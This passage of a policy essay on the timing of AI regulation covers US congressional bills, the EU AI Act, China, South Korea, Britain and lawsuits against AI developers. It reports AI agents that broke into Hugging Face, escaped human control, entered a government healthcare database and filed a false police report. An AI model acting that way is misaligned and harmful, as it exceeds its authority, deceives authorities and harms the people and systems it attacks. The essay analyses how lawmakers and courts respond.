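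The September proposals are more plausibly responses to the Hugging Face incident, which the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited when they announced it. But by then there had also been warnings from inside the industry. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and on 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Three days later, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The incident was two months old by then, so the industry warnings may have mattered more.

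Congress had little time to pass any of them before the midterms. The House had only the week of 14 September left before a recess that would last until after the election, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. The same day, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election was essentially gone.

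In Kingdon's terms, the intrusion strengthened the problem stream, and the June draft had already supplied a solution. The politics stream was unfavorable because the president and the Speaker didn't want a law. So the theory can explain why the intrusion produced bills but no votes. It would be harder to defend if both leaders had been receptive and Congress had still done nothing.

By early December, less than five months had passed since the intrusion. Congress took 73 days to pass the 1838 steamboat law after the *Moselle* exploded, about eight months to pass the drug law after the sulfanilamide deaths and 17 months to pass the oil spill law after the *Exxon Valdez*. The intrusion didn't lead to a law as quickly as the *Moselle* explosion did, but it's too early to rule out a slower response.

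### The November election

Democrats won both houses on 3 November 2026, and much of the press treated the result as partly a vote on AI. The evidence for that reading is an exit poll in which 56% of respondents called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice of congressional candidate (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

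That wording supports few conclusions about frontier AI. It combines two subjects, so a voter angry about a nearby data center's electricity use counts the same as one who fears that AI will escape human control. It also combines two answers, "crucial" and "major", and a voter can call several issues major. Nor does it show what voters want, since someone who likes AI could give the same answer as someone who wants to ban it.

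News outlets made the problem worse by describing the result differently. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes "AI data centers" as a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) mentions only data centers. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, which shows their views on data centers much more clearly than their views on AI models. In a separate analysis, CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and emphasised the cost of living. The Democrats might well have won the same majorities even if AI had never come up.

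An AP-NORC poll from September is a better measure of opinion on the technology itself. In it, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but people can believe that without wanting a particular bill or basing their vote on the issue.

The election changed who will make decisions about AI in Congress, even if AI didn't decide the result. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator, won a seat in the House. Trahan, who had needed Republican support to get anything through the old House, began changing her bill.

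On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act, under which the federal rules would override state laws that protect people less but leave more protective ones in force. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

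The new version should be easier to pass in the House, where Lieu, for example, has said he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling. But it could be harder to get through the Senate and signed into law. Although the election strengthened the side that wants a strong federal law, the bill needs at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, even if all 56 Democrats support it. It also needs the signature of Trump, who wants to displace state AI laws, and a floor would leave the strictest ones in place.

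The new members take office in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires and has to be reintroduced. Lieu wants his bill passed before then.

### A president against the developers

Trump opposed rules in September, while leading developers were calling for them. On 14 September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax".

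A simple version of the elite-interest account, in which rich companies get the laws they ask for, doesn't fit these events well. The industry wanted preemption in 2025 and lost the vote 99 to 1. Its leaders then asked for federal oversight and hadn't got that either. Defenders of the account could reply that companies can make general appeals without giving anything up, and that they haven't united behind one bill. The companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, so their public calls for government action may overstate how much they want a law.

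The powerful in this account also include officeholders. Trump, the most powerful of them, benefits from delay, which would explain why Congress hasn't acted. According to the Associated Press, he regards the AI industry as an engine of the stock market. This explanation may be true, but the account will fit almost any outcome unless it includes a prediction of whether the companies or the president will prevail when their interests conflict.

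The functional-need account has trouble explaining why Congress has taken longer than the states. The intrusion made the danger more visible everywhere, and catastrophic risks cross state lines, so a federal law should be at least as useful as a state one. The best defense of the account is that state laws have already met part of the need. The safety plans that developers must publish under California law are available to everyone, so a federal disclosure law would add less. But states can't meet other needs, such as a national power to stop a dangerous model, and Congress hasn't met those either.

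The attention account fits 2026 best so far, as long as it includes elections as well as accidents. The number of proposals rose after the summer's incidents, and Trahan rewrote her bill within three weeks of the midterms. But this account is also the easiest to support, because so far there is only activity to explain, and introducing a bill requires very little of a member of Congress.

### Judging a case that isn't finished

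Congress's regulatory lag on frontier AI is more than four years, and nobody knows how much more. Statisticians call such a case censored, because the study ends before the event happens. It would be wrong to drop the case, which would make lags look too short, or to record it as a law that never came.

Congress's failure to pass a law so far therefore can't refute an explanation of when laws pass, unless that explanation includes a deadline. Someone who says Congress will act when companies unite, when the harm becomes intolerable, or when a disaster coincides with a receptive president can always say that the condition hasn't been met yet. The missing law is still evidence, but its weight depends on how soon a law would be expected under each explanation.

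Suppose one hypothetical forecast gives Congress a 10% chance of passing a law in each month after the intrusion, and another gives it 2%. The chance of five months without a law is 0.9^5, or 59%, under the first forecast and 0.98^5, or 90%, under the second. The lack of a law so far therefore favours the slower forecast by only about 1.5 to one. If Congress still hasn't passed a law after 24 months, the chances will be 8% and 62%, which will favour the slower forecast by almost eight to one.

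The monthly chance won't stay constant. It was probably close to zero in October, when the House was away, and it could rise in January and again if a president with different views takes office in 2029. DeShazo and Freeman had good reasons in 2007 to expect a federal climate law soon. After one year their forecast seemed only premature, and it took many more years to show how wrong it was about the timing.

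## Why do the dates differ between countries?

Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a law on frontier AI. Britain's governing party promised one in 2024 but had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. By then, China, the EU and South Korea all had binding rules. These governments were all watching the same technology develop, so the technology alone can't explain why the dates differ.

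Three differences between the countries might explain the dates. Law may come earlier where few local companies build frontier models, because fewer powerful firms object. It may also come earlier where the state already regulates the internet closely and has experienced officials and suitable legal powers. Or the countries with earlier laws may already have been working on AI rules when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

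### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what people used them for, such as screening job applicants. A model with no fixed purpose didn't fit, and governments noticed this well before ChatGPT. National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council. Slovenia, its chair in November 2021, suggested an article that month that would have left general-purpose systems mostly exempt. France, the next chair, circulated a text in May 2022 that placed duties on them. The Council adopted a version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for anyone to have drafted it in response.

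ChatGPT had more effect on what the rules required. The Council's text had left most of the detail for later. The European Parliament added its own duties in June 2023, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy that also follows the EU's. Negotiators then proposed a stricter tier for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold only a handful of models had reached.

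American companies were lobbying the EU before ChatGPT's release. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. It reported that Google and Microsoft had also pressed for lighter duties on model developers. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply, but he withdrew the remark within days.

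The most serious resistance came from France, Germany and Italy, which proposed in November 2023 that model developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, instead of binding rules. France had a promising developer in Mistral, a Paris start-up, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Mistral argued that the EU should regulate products rather than the models underneath them. One of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022.

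France's change of position is some of the best European evidence for the elite-interest account. The same president was in office in May 2022, when French officials circulated proposed duties on general-purpose systems, and in November 2023, when France opposed binding rules on models. Mistral's founders started the company between those dates, in April 2023. The comparison isn't perfect, because France chaired the Council in May 2022 and the chair is supposed to broker a compromise. The duties under discussion in 2023 were also stricter. Italy had no comparable company to protect, so its opposition needs another explanation.

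The three governments lost on the main question. After marathon talks, negotiators agreed on 8 December 2023 that all developers of general-purpose models would have binding duties, with more for developers of the most powerful models. The opponents did win exemptions from some of the basic duties for open-source developers such as Mistral, and a threshold for the stricter tier far above the models Mistral had released. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study how companies and governments compete over AI rules, cite Mistral as a partial case of regulatory capture. That seems a fair description of the exemptions, but the deal still came within weeks of objections from three of the EU's largest members.

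The election calendar helps explain the speed of the EU talks. Europeans were due to elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and lawyers and translators needed months to prepare the text for a final vote. If the talks had failed in December 2023, supporters would have risked starting again with different legislators.

### What the EU postponed and what it didn't

Codes of conduct returned as a supplement to the law. The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, about ten weeks late but before the duties began on 2 August (Lewis Silkin, 2025). Signing is voluntary and gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

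Earlier that month, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused. Four months later it proposed the Digital Omnibus, and legislators reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses but did not change the dates for model developers.

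Officials had a practical reason for the difference. Companies were supposed to show that high-risk systems were safe by following detailed technical standards, but the standards bodies hadn't finished writing them. Model developers already had a code of practice that served a similar purpose.

Duties on high-risk uses would have fallen on thousands of European banks, manufacturers and employers, while those on frontier models fall mainly on a few American companies. Anyone who explains the timing by domestic interests would expect the EU to postpone the first and keep the second, as it did, but would also have to explain why Mistral didn't get the pause it asked for. The Commission originally wanted the new start date for the high-risk duties to depend on when the standards were ready, but legislators set fixed dates instead. The lack of standards therefore justified the delay but didn't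 determine its length.

### China acted before ChatGPT

China issued its deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, so alarm about ChatGPT can't have caused them. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had published a draft that January.

Public alarm that predated ChatGPT may have contributed to China's early rules. In 2019 the face-swapping app Zao spread quickly across China and prompted complaints about privacy, and later that year the government required labels on synthetic audio and video. This timing counts against the idea that ChatGPT prompted every government to regulate, but not against all explanations based on harm or public worry. It also suggests that officials can act on an expected problem without a disaster. Their motive was partly to keep control of information, since synthetic media can spread political messages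 that the Chinese state wants to suppress. The rules serve that interest whether or not they also protect the public from fraud.

China added to its deep synthesis rules, rather than replacing them, when it issued separate measures on generative AI less than eight months later. The older rules stayed in force, and the new measures rely on them for labelling, although the term "deep synthesis" failed to catch on. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, instead presents the deep synthesis rules as an early attempt that ChatGPT made obsolete almost immediately.

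China's 2023 measures are a closer match for European and American rules on frontier AI. The regulator published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than four weeks after Baidu presented China's first prominent rival to ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, so few people there could have suffered harm from such chatbots by then. The regulator could move fast because it didn't need a vote in the legislature. China has been slower to pass a general AI statute. Its cabinet put one on its legislative plan in 2023 and 2024 but left it off in 2025.

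The measures also benefited companies. The draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was truthful, but the final version only required them to take steps to improve its quality. On 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public. As with Nevada's law on self-driving cars, the measures came early partly because they gave companies permission to launch.

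China does not fit well with the idea that law comes late where the domestic industry is strong. It had the earliest rules, even though it had more companies building large models than any country except the United States. A powerful industry can delay a law only if it can influence the officials who write it. Chinese technology companies had just been through a severe regulatory crackdown in 2020 and 2021, which suggests they had little influence.

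### South Korea's bill died once

Members of South Korea's National Assembly had been proposing AI bills since 2020. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, a subcommittee merged several of them into one. The merged bill let companies release AI products first and face restrictions later. Civil society groups and the national human rights commission opposed this approach.

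The bill then stayed in committee for over a year. In May 2024 South Korea hosted the summit at which AI companies signed the Seoul commitments, and about a week later the Assembly's term ended and the bill expired. A pending bill and international attention were therefore not enough to produce a law. The next Assembly merged 19 new bills and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, almost unanimously. The country's attention was elsewhere at the time, because legislators had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol twelve days earlier over his declaration of martial law.

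The Act's contents help explain why a divided Assembly could agree on it. Much of it promotes the industry, with support for data centers, training data and start-ups, and its penalties are very small by European standards. South Korea has its own model developers, including Naver and LG, which might have opposed a harsher law. The timing seems to reflect a long negotiation over a mild bill more than a response to harm, and the election delayed the bill by at least seven months.

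### Governments that compete with each other

A government that regulates AI also has to consider where companies will go. Lancieri and colleagues describe this as a game with up to four moves. First the government decides whether to regulate, and then companies decide whether to comply with the rules or evade them. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Finally, companies may withdraw from the market, as Google did from China.

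Each government also competes with others for investment. Companies can exploit this by moving an activity to a place with easier rules (regulatory arbitrage) or by persuading officials to adopt rules that suit them. Lancieri and his coauthors develop this argument in *AI regulation* (2025), whose abstract describes a trade-off between the risk of arbitrage and the burden of many incompatible national regimes. They expect governments to act independently on sensitive matters such as computing power and training data, and to cooperate only where they benefit.

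The article is about which rules will emerge rather than when, but it has implications for timing. A government should regulate when

s × H > E + I,

where H is the harm that full compliance would prevent, s is the share of that harm it can actually prevent once some companies evade the rules, E is the cost of enforcement, and I is the cost of losing investment. Law should come sooner when officials start to take the harm more seriously, and later when a rival country deregulates and makes it more attractive for companies to move.

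Market size also affects when countries pass laws. Suppose a law costs a developer $500 million a year to follow, and the developer earns $2 billion a year in a large market and $300 million in a small one. The developer would comply if the large market passed the law, but would leave the small market if it passed the law first. Once the developer has built its safety systems for the large market, following the same law in the small one might cost only $20 million more, so it would stay. Small countries therefore have reason to wait for a large one to pass a law and then copy it, unless they hope to attract companies that want to avoid the rules.

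The EU fits the prediction about large markets, but South Korea and Britain don't. South Korea's economy is about half the size of Britain's, so developers would lose less by leaving it, yet South Korea passed a law and Britain didn't. Both countries could have borrowed from the EU's AI Act, so that option alone doesn't explain the difference.

The framework is also hard to test on a country that has not regulated. Lancieri and colleagues accept that a government may decline to regulate because it sees little harm, because companies have captured it, or because enforcement costs too much. We can't tell from the absence of a law which reason applied, so the evidence has to come from what ministers said and did.

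### Britain's missing bill

When ChatGPT appeared, Britain's policy was not to legislate on AI. In a July 2022 paper, the government had told existing regulators to police uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and in a March 2023 white paper it called specific rules on large models premature. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit that November but said Britain wouldn't rush to regulate. Ritchie and colleagues quote Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, calling Sunak an "inaction man".

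Britain's Labour Party went into the July 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. A British government with a majority that large can pass almost any bill it treats as a priority, so the obstacles that slow the US Congress don't explain Britain's delay.

The promise weakened almost immediately. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". UKTN (2024), a technology news site, pointed out that this wasn't a firm commitment to a bill. Lewis Silkin reported in July 2025 that Kyle, by then technology secretary, had postponed a broader AI bill to the next parliamentary session. By September the government hadn't published a consultation, according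 to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that none was an AI bill.

Ministers seem to have worried most about investment. Ritchie and colleagues suggest they feared losing investment from companies that could move elsewhere, especially American ones. Kyle said he was dealing with companies that outspent the British state on innovation and that he had to treat them with the statecraft usually reserved for other countries. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with his administration. This fits the prediction that deregulation in one country delays laws in others, but Labour had already let seven months pass by then, so Trump can explain only part of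 the delay.

Copyright made the bill harder to pass. In 2025, while considering a bill on data, the two houses of Parliament fought over whether AI companies could train models on protected works. Any broader AI bill was likely to reopen that fight and draw in musicians, publishers and film-makers as well as a handful of model developers. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article on the Labour news site LabourList, blamed "competing priorities", which is probably true but doesn't explain why other bills took priority.

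Britain also had a substitute for legislation. Its AI Security Institute, which Sunak's government founded as the AI Safety Institute, tests many leading models before release, with the developers' agreement. When asked about AI regulation, Narayan, a technology minister, cited the institute's work alongside existing rules in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A law that angered developers might have put this access at risk, though the access was never secure. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using some frontier models in 2026, and in October the institute had only recently resumed its tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

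Public support for AI regulation didn't force the British government to act. City AM cites YouGov polling in which nearly four in five people supported an AI regulator and 90% wanted developers to get approval before training frontier models. These figures don't show how many people would change their vote over AI. Ministers can safely ignore a popular policy while few voters are paying attention, as with takeovers in Culpepper's study.

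### What the summer of 2026 changed in Britain

Andy Burnham became UK prime minister in July 2026, the month in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked him to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government called this the wrong approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Labour MP Alex Sobel had already introduced a bill to ban it, but bills from individual members rarely become law without government support (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

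Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister, argued that Britain didn't need a ban because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed works in Britain risks a lawsuit from their owners, which is different from a ban on training. Developers can also train abroad and sell in Britain, a form of regulatory arbitrage.

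Within days, Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to consider ways of reporting serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had announced no new powers, timetable or duties on developers.

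A week later, on 19 October, the government did propose a new power. It tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Commentators disagree about how far the power would reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, who heads a security company, describes it in the opinion piece *Cyber security* as a power to gather information after an AI agent has escaped human control and caused an incident. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Further regulations and a consultation have to follow, so any duty on developers would start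 later than the Act.

Even so, the amendment is useful evidence about timing. Miller reports that the Hugging Face intrusion is widely seen as the reason for it. The government had failed for two years to produce a frontier AI bill, but it added a clause on AI agents to an existing bill about three months after the incident became public. That bill was already available to amend when ministers wanted to respond, much as the draft AI Act was when ChatGPT appeared.

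Burnham went further on 30 November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning from the AI Security Institute. He told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced no frontier AI bill. Burnham instead wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at a summit in November 2027. A common standard would suit a country that fears losing investment by acting alone, but it could also give ministers a reason to delay a national law for another year.

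### Five cases and too many explanations

The table compares the five jurisdictions on the three characteristics that might explain their dates. The entries are rough judgments.

| | Domestic industry when ChatGPT appeared | Close regulation of the internet | AI rules under way when ChatGPT appeared | Binding rule on developers by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Large | Yes | Yes | Yes |
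| EU | Small | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Medium | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | One leading developer, owned by Google | Partly | No | No |
| United States (Congress) | The largest | No | No | No |

The size of a country's AI industry doesn't explain whether it has binding rules. The EU and the United States fit the idea that a large industry delays regulation, but China had a large industry and regulated first. Britain had only one leading developer and still has no binding rules, though ministers who hope to attract foreign companies may be as cautious about regulating as ministers protecting their own.

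Existing regulation of the internet explains the differences better. Governments with experienced regulators can introduce new rules at lower cost, as Mulligan and Shleifer's fixed-cost theory suggests. But Britain passed a demanding Online Safety Act in October 2023, with an established regulator to enforce it, and still produced no law on frontier developers.

Only the third characteristic matches all five outcomes, and the match depends partly on hindsight. South Korea counts as having rules under way because legislators had introduced AI bills that a committee later took up. Members of Congress had also introduced an AI bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, but that bill counts as inactive mainly because it did not advance. If both countries counted as having a bill, the match would disappear. A bill in progress is also not necessary, since California had no frontier AI bill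 in November 2022 and enacted SB 53 less than three years later.

With so few cases, a perfect match is also easy to find by chance. A characteristic randomly assigned to three of the five jurisdictions has a one-in-ten chance of matching exactly the three with rules. A researcher who tries ten such characteristics, all unrelated, has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one perfect match.

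The five jurisdictions aren't independent either. South Korean legislators could study the AI Act before they passed their own law, and British ministers watched what the US government did. The rules also differ so much that recording only whether a jurisdiction has them leaves out most of the important information. China's measures control what chatbots tell the public, while the EU's stricter tier deals with large-scale harm, so the two may have largely different causes.

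Having a bill under way may itself reflect an earlier willingness to regulate AI. When ChatGPT was released in 2022, the EU had a bill because its officials had spent years planning to regulate AI, and Britain had none because successive governments had decided against it. The bill can explain why the EU was able to respond within a year, but not why the Commission proposed it in 2021.

Changes within one country are easier to interpret than differences between countries, because the country's institutions stay mostly the same. France turned against binding rules on models after a French developer appeared, which supports the elite-interest account of what governments want. Britain amended its cyber bill after the Hugging Face intrusion, which supports the view that accidents determine when governments act. Each is a single episode, and neither set the date of a law on its own. The French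 objections didn't stop the AI Act, and by early December the British amendment had not become law.

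## When do courts constrain AI developers?

AI developers have duties under copyright, negligence and consumer law even where legislatures have passed no law on frontier AI. A judge can enforce these duties if somebody brings a case.

A claimant usually has to show that the developer broke a legal duty and that this caused an injury. Authors whose books a company copied can do this fairly easily, because unauthorised copying is itself the injury. Parents who blame a chatbot for a child's suicide have more trouble proving the cause. People who fear a catastrophe that hasn't happened may have no injury to show. Courts are therefore likely to act first on the harms that are easiest to prove, which may not be the most serious.

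### From complaint to appeal

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, which requires the developer to preserve relevant evidence but not to change its products. The developer then usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* took seven months to go from filing to a ruling that let most of the claims proceed. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In her May 2025 ruling, Judge Anne Conway wasn't prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and she treated the app as a product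 for claims about its design.

The ruling didn't require either company to change anything, but it exposed them to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. A developer may receive its first binding order during discovery. From May to September 2025, for example, a judge's order in the *New York Times*'s copyright case required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

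If the parties don't settle, the judge may decide the case on the written evidence or send it to trial. A trial can end without a decision on what the developer did. According to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), a jury in Oakland took less than two hours in May 2026 to find that Elon Musk had sued too late over OpenAI's move towards a for-profit model. His companies' separate antitrust suit against OpenAI is due for trial on 15 March 2027, almost 19 months after it was filed in August 2025. The loser of a trial can appeal, which may take years.

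Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case on undisclosed terms, before any judge or jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. Conway's decision doesn't bind other courts, because she is a trial judge. Character Technologies had already made its most visible change to the product in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. No court ordered that change, though the lawsuits may have prompted it.

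### What the copyright cases changed

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over its use of their books to train Claude. In June 2025 the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* ruled that training on the books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission, but that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library was not (The Indian Express, *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*).

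That left a trial in December 2025 to decide what Anthropic owed for the piracy. American law sets damages at between $750 and $150,000 per work and reserves the highest amounts for deliberate copying. For the roughly 482,000 works that the settlement covered, the total could have been from $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

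Another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic had to pay about $3,000 per work, before legal fees, and destroy the pirated files. It could keep training models on books it had bought. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) points out that the settlement doesn't cover Claude's outputs, Anthropic's future conduct or works missing from the list. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing. Because the main parties settled, no appeal court reviewed the ruling that training was fair use. In a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won on fair use but is still fighting a claim that it uploaded pirated books to other people.

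In Germany, the Munich Regional Court went further on 11 November 2025, when it ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. GEMA had sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that simple requests, such as asking for a song's chorus, made ChatGPT return the lyrics almost word for word. The judges concluded that the models contained copies of the lyrics, even if only as numerical probabilities. OpenAI relied on a European exception for text and data mining, but the court held that the exception covers temporary analysis, not lasting copies, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*.

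The court awarded damages and prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics again. OpenAI can still train models, but it faces legal trouble if it offers Germans a model that has memorised protected text. Blocking the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers may not be enough, because the court also objected to the copy inside the model. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had appealed, arguing that its models learn statistical patterns and don't store copies. The appeal still appeared to be open in early December.

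Training a model abroad may not protect a developer from such claims. In 2026 the same Munich court ruled against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges found infringement even in training done in the United States, after discussing the American fair use doctrine for 30 pages. An English court had reached nearly the opposite result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Part of that case failed because the relevant acts took place abroad, and the judge didn't accept that the model was itself a copy.

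### Why the suits over harm to users are slower

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August that year. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to show that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused the death.

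By February 2026, *Raine* was one of 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California's state courts. A judge agreed to coordinate the suits and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Coordination avoids deciding the same questions repeatedly, but it can delay the earliest cases. More families have sued since then, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in October. No verdict in *Raine* had been reported by early December, so the case had not yet limited OpenAI's training or releases, or required it to pay anything.

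Even small procedural disputes can take months. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, sued OpenAI in federal court in December 2025, while his mother's estate sued in state court. OpenAI objected to defending both suits at once. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge rejected the objection on 13 April 2026. The ruling decided only that both suits could continue.

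OpenAI also disputes that older law fits its technology. Survivors and victims' families sued it in Florida over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The suspect had allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information. The claimants amended their suits, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them. If the court agrees with OpenAI, its decision will conflict with Conway's.

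Most such cases will probably settle, but a ruling may still be likely if there are enough of them. If each of 12 suits had an independent 90% chance of settling, the chance that at least one would reach a verdict would be 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. Coordinating the suits reduces that chance because it makes it easier for OpenAI to settle them all together.

### Lawsuits after the agents escaped

Since the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, several claimants have asked courts to restrict the development of frontier models. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and its alleged role in the shooting. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. A judge can grant this kind of temporary order before trial if the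 claimant is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. Florida was able to respond within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure partly because it could add the request to an existing case, much as British ministers could amend an existing cyber bill.

Uthmeier cited the public warnings of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as evidence. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," he wrote of OpenAI and Altman, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). A general call for regulation does a company little harm in a legislature, but an opponent can use it in court. OpenAI had voluntarily paused training of its most capable models three days earlier. It could end that pause whenever it chose, but a judge would have to lift an injunction.

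On 14 October eight more states, led by both Republicans and Democrats, sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection and public nuisance law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the attorneys general did not wait for federal rules. The states want penalties, changes to ChatGPT, and limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026). *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the suits also cover the company's rogue agents.

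On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents in which AI agents entered an Australian government healthcare database and filed a false report with the Philadelphia police.

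The nonprofits may struggle to show that they have standing to sue, because they didn't own the systems that the agents attacked. California's unfair competition law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. The state's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter the conduct it complains about, so the claim could still succeed. But a judge may hesitate to stop five companies' research under a general law on business practices.

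Suing five companies at least avoids a weakness in Florida's request, which would restrict OpenAI but not its rivals. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI's spokesman made a similar objection when he called for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". Florida's request was still pending when the nonprofits sued.

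| Case | Filed | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
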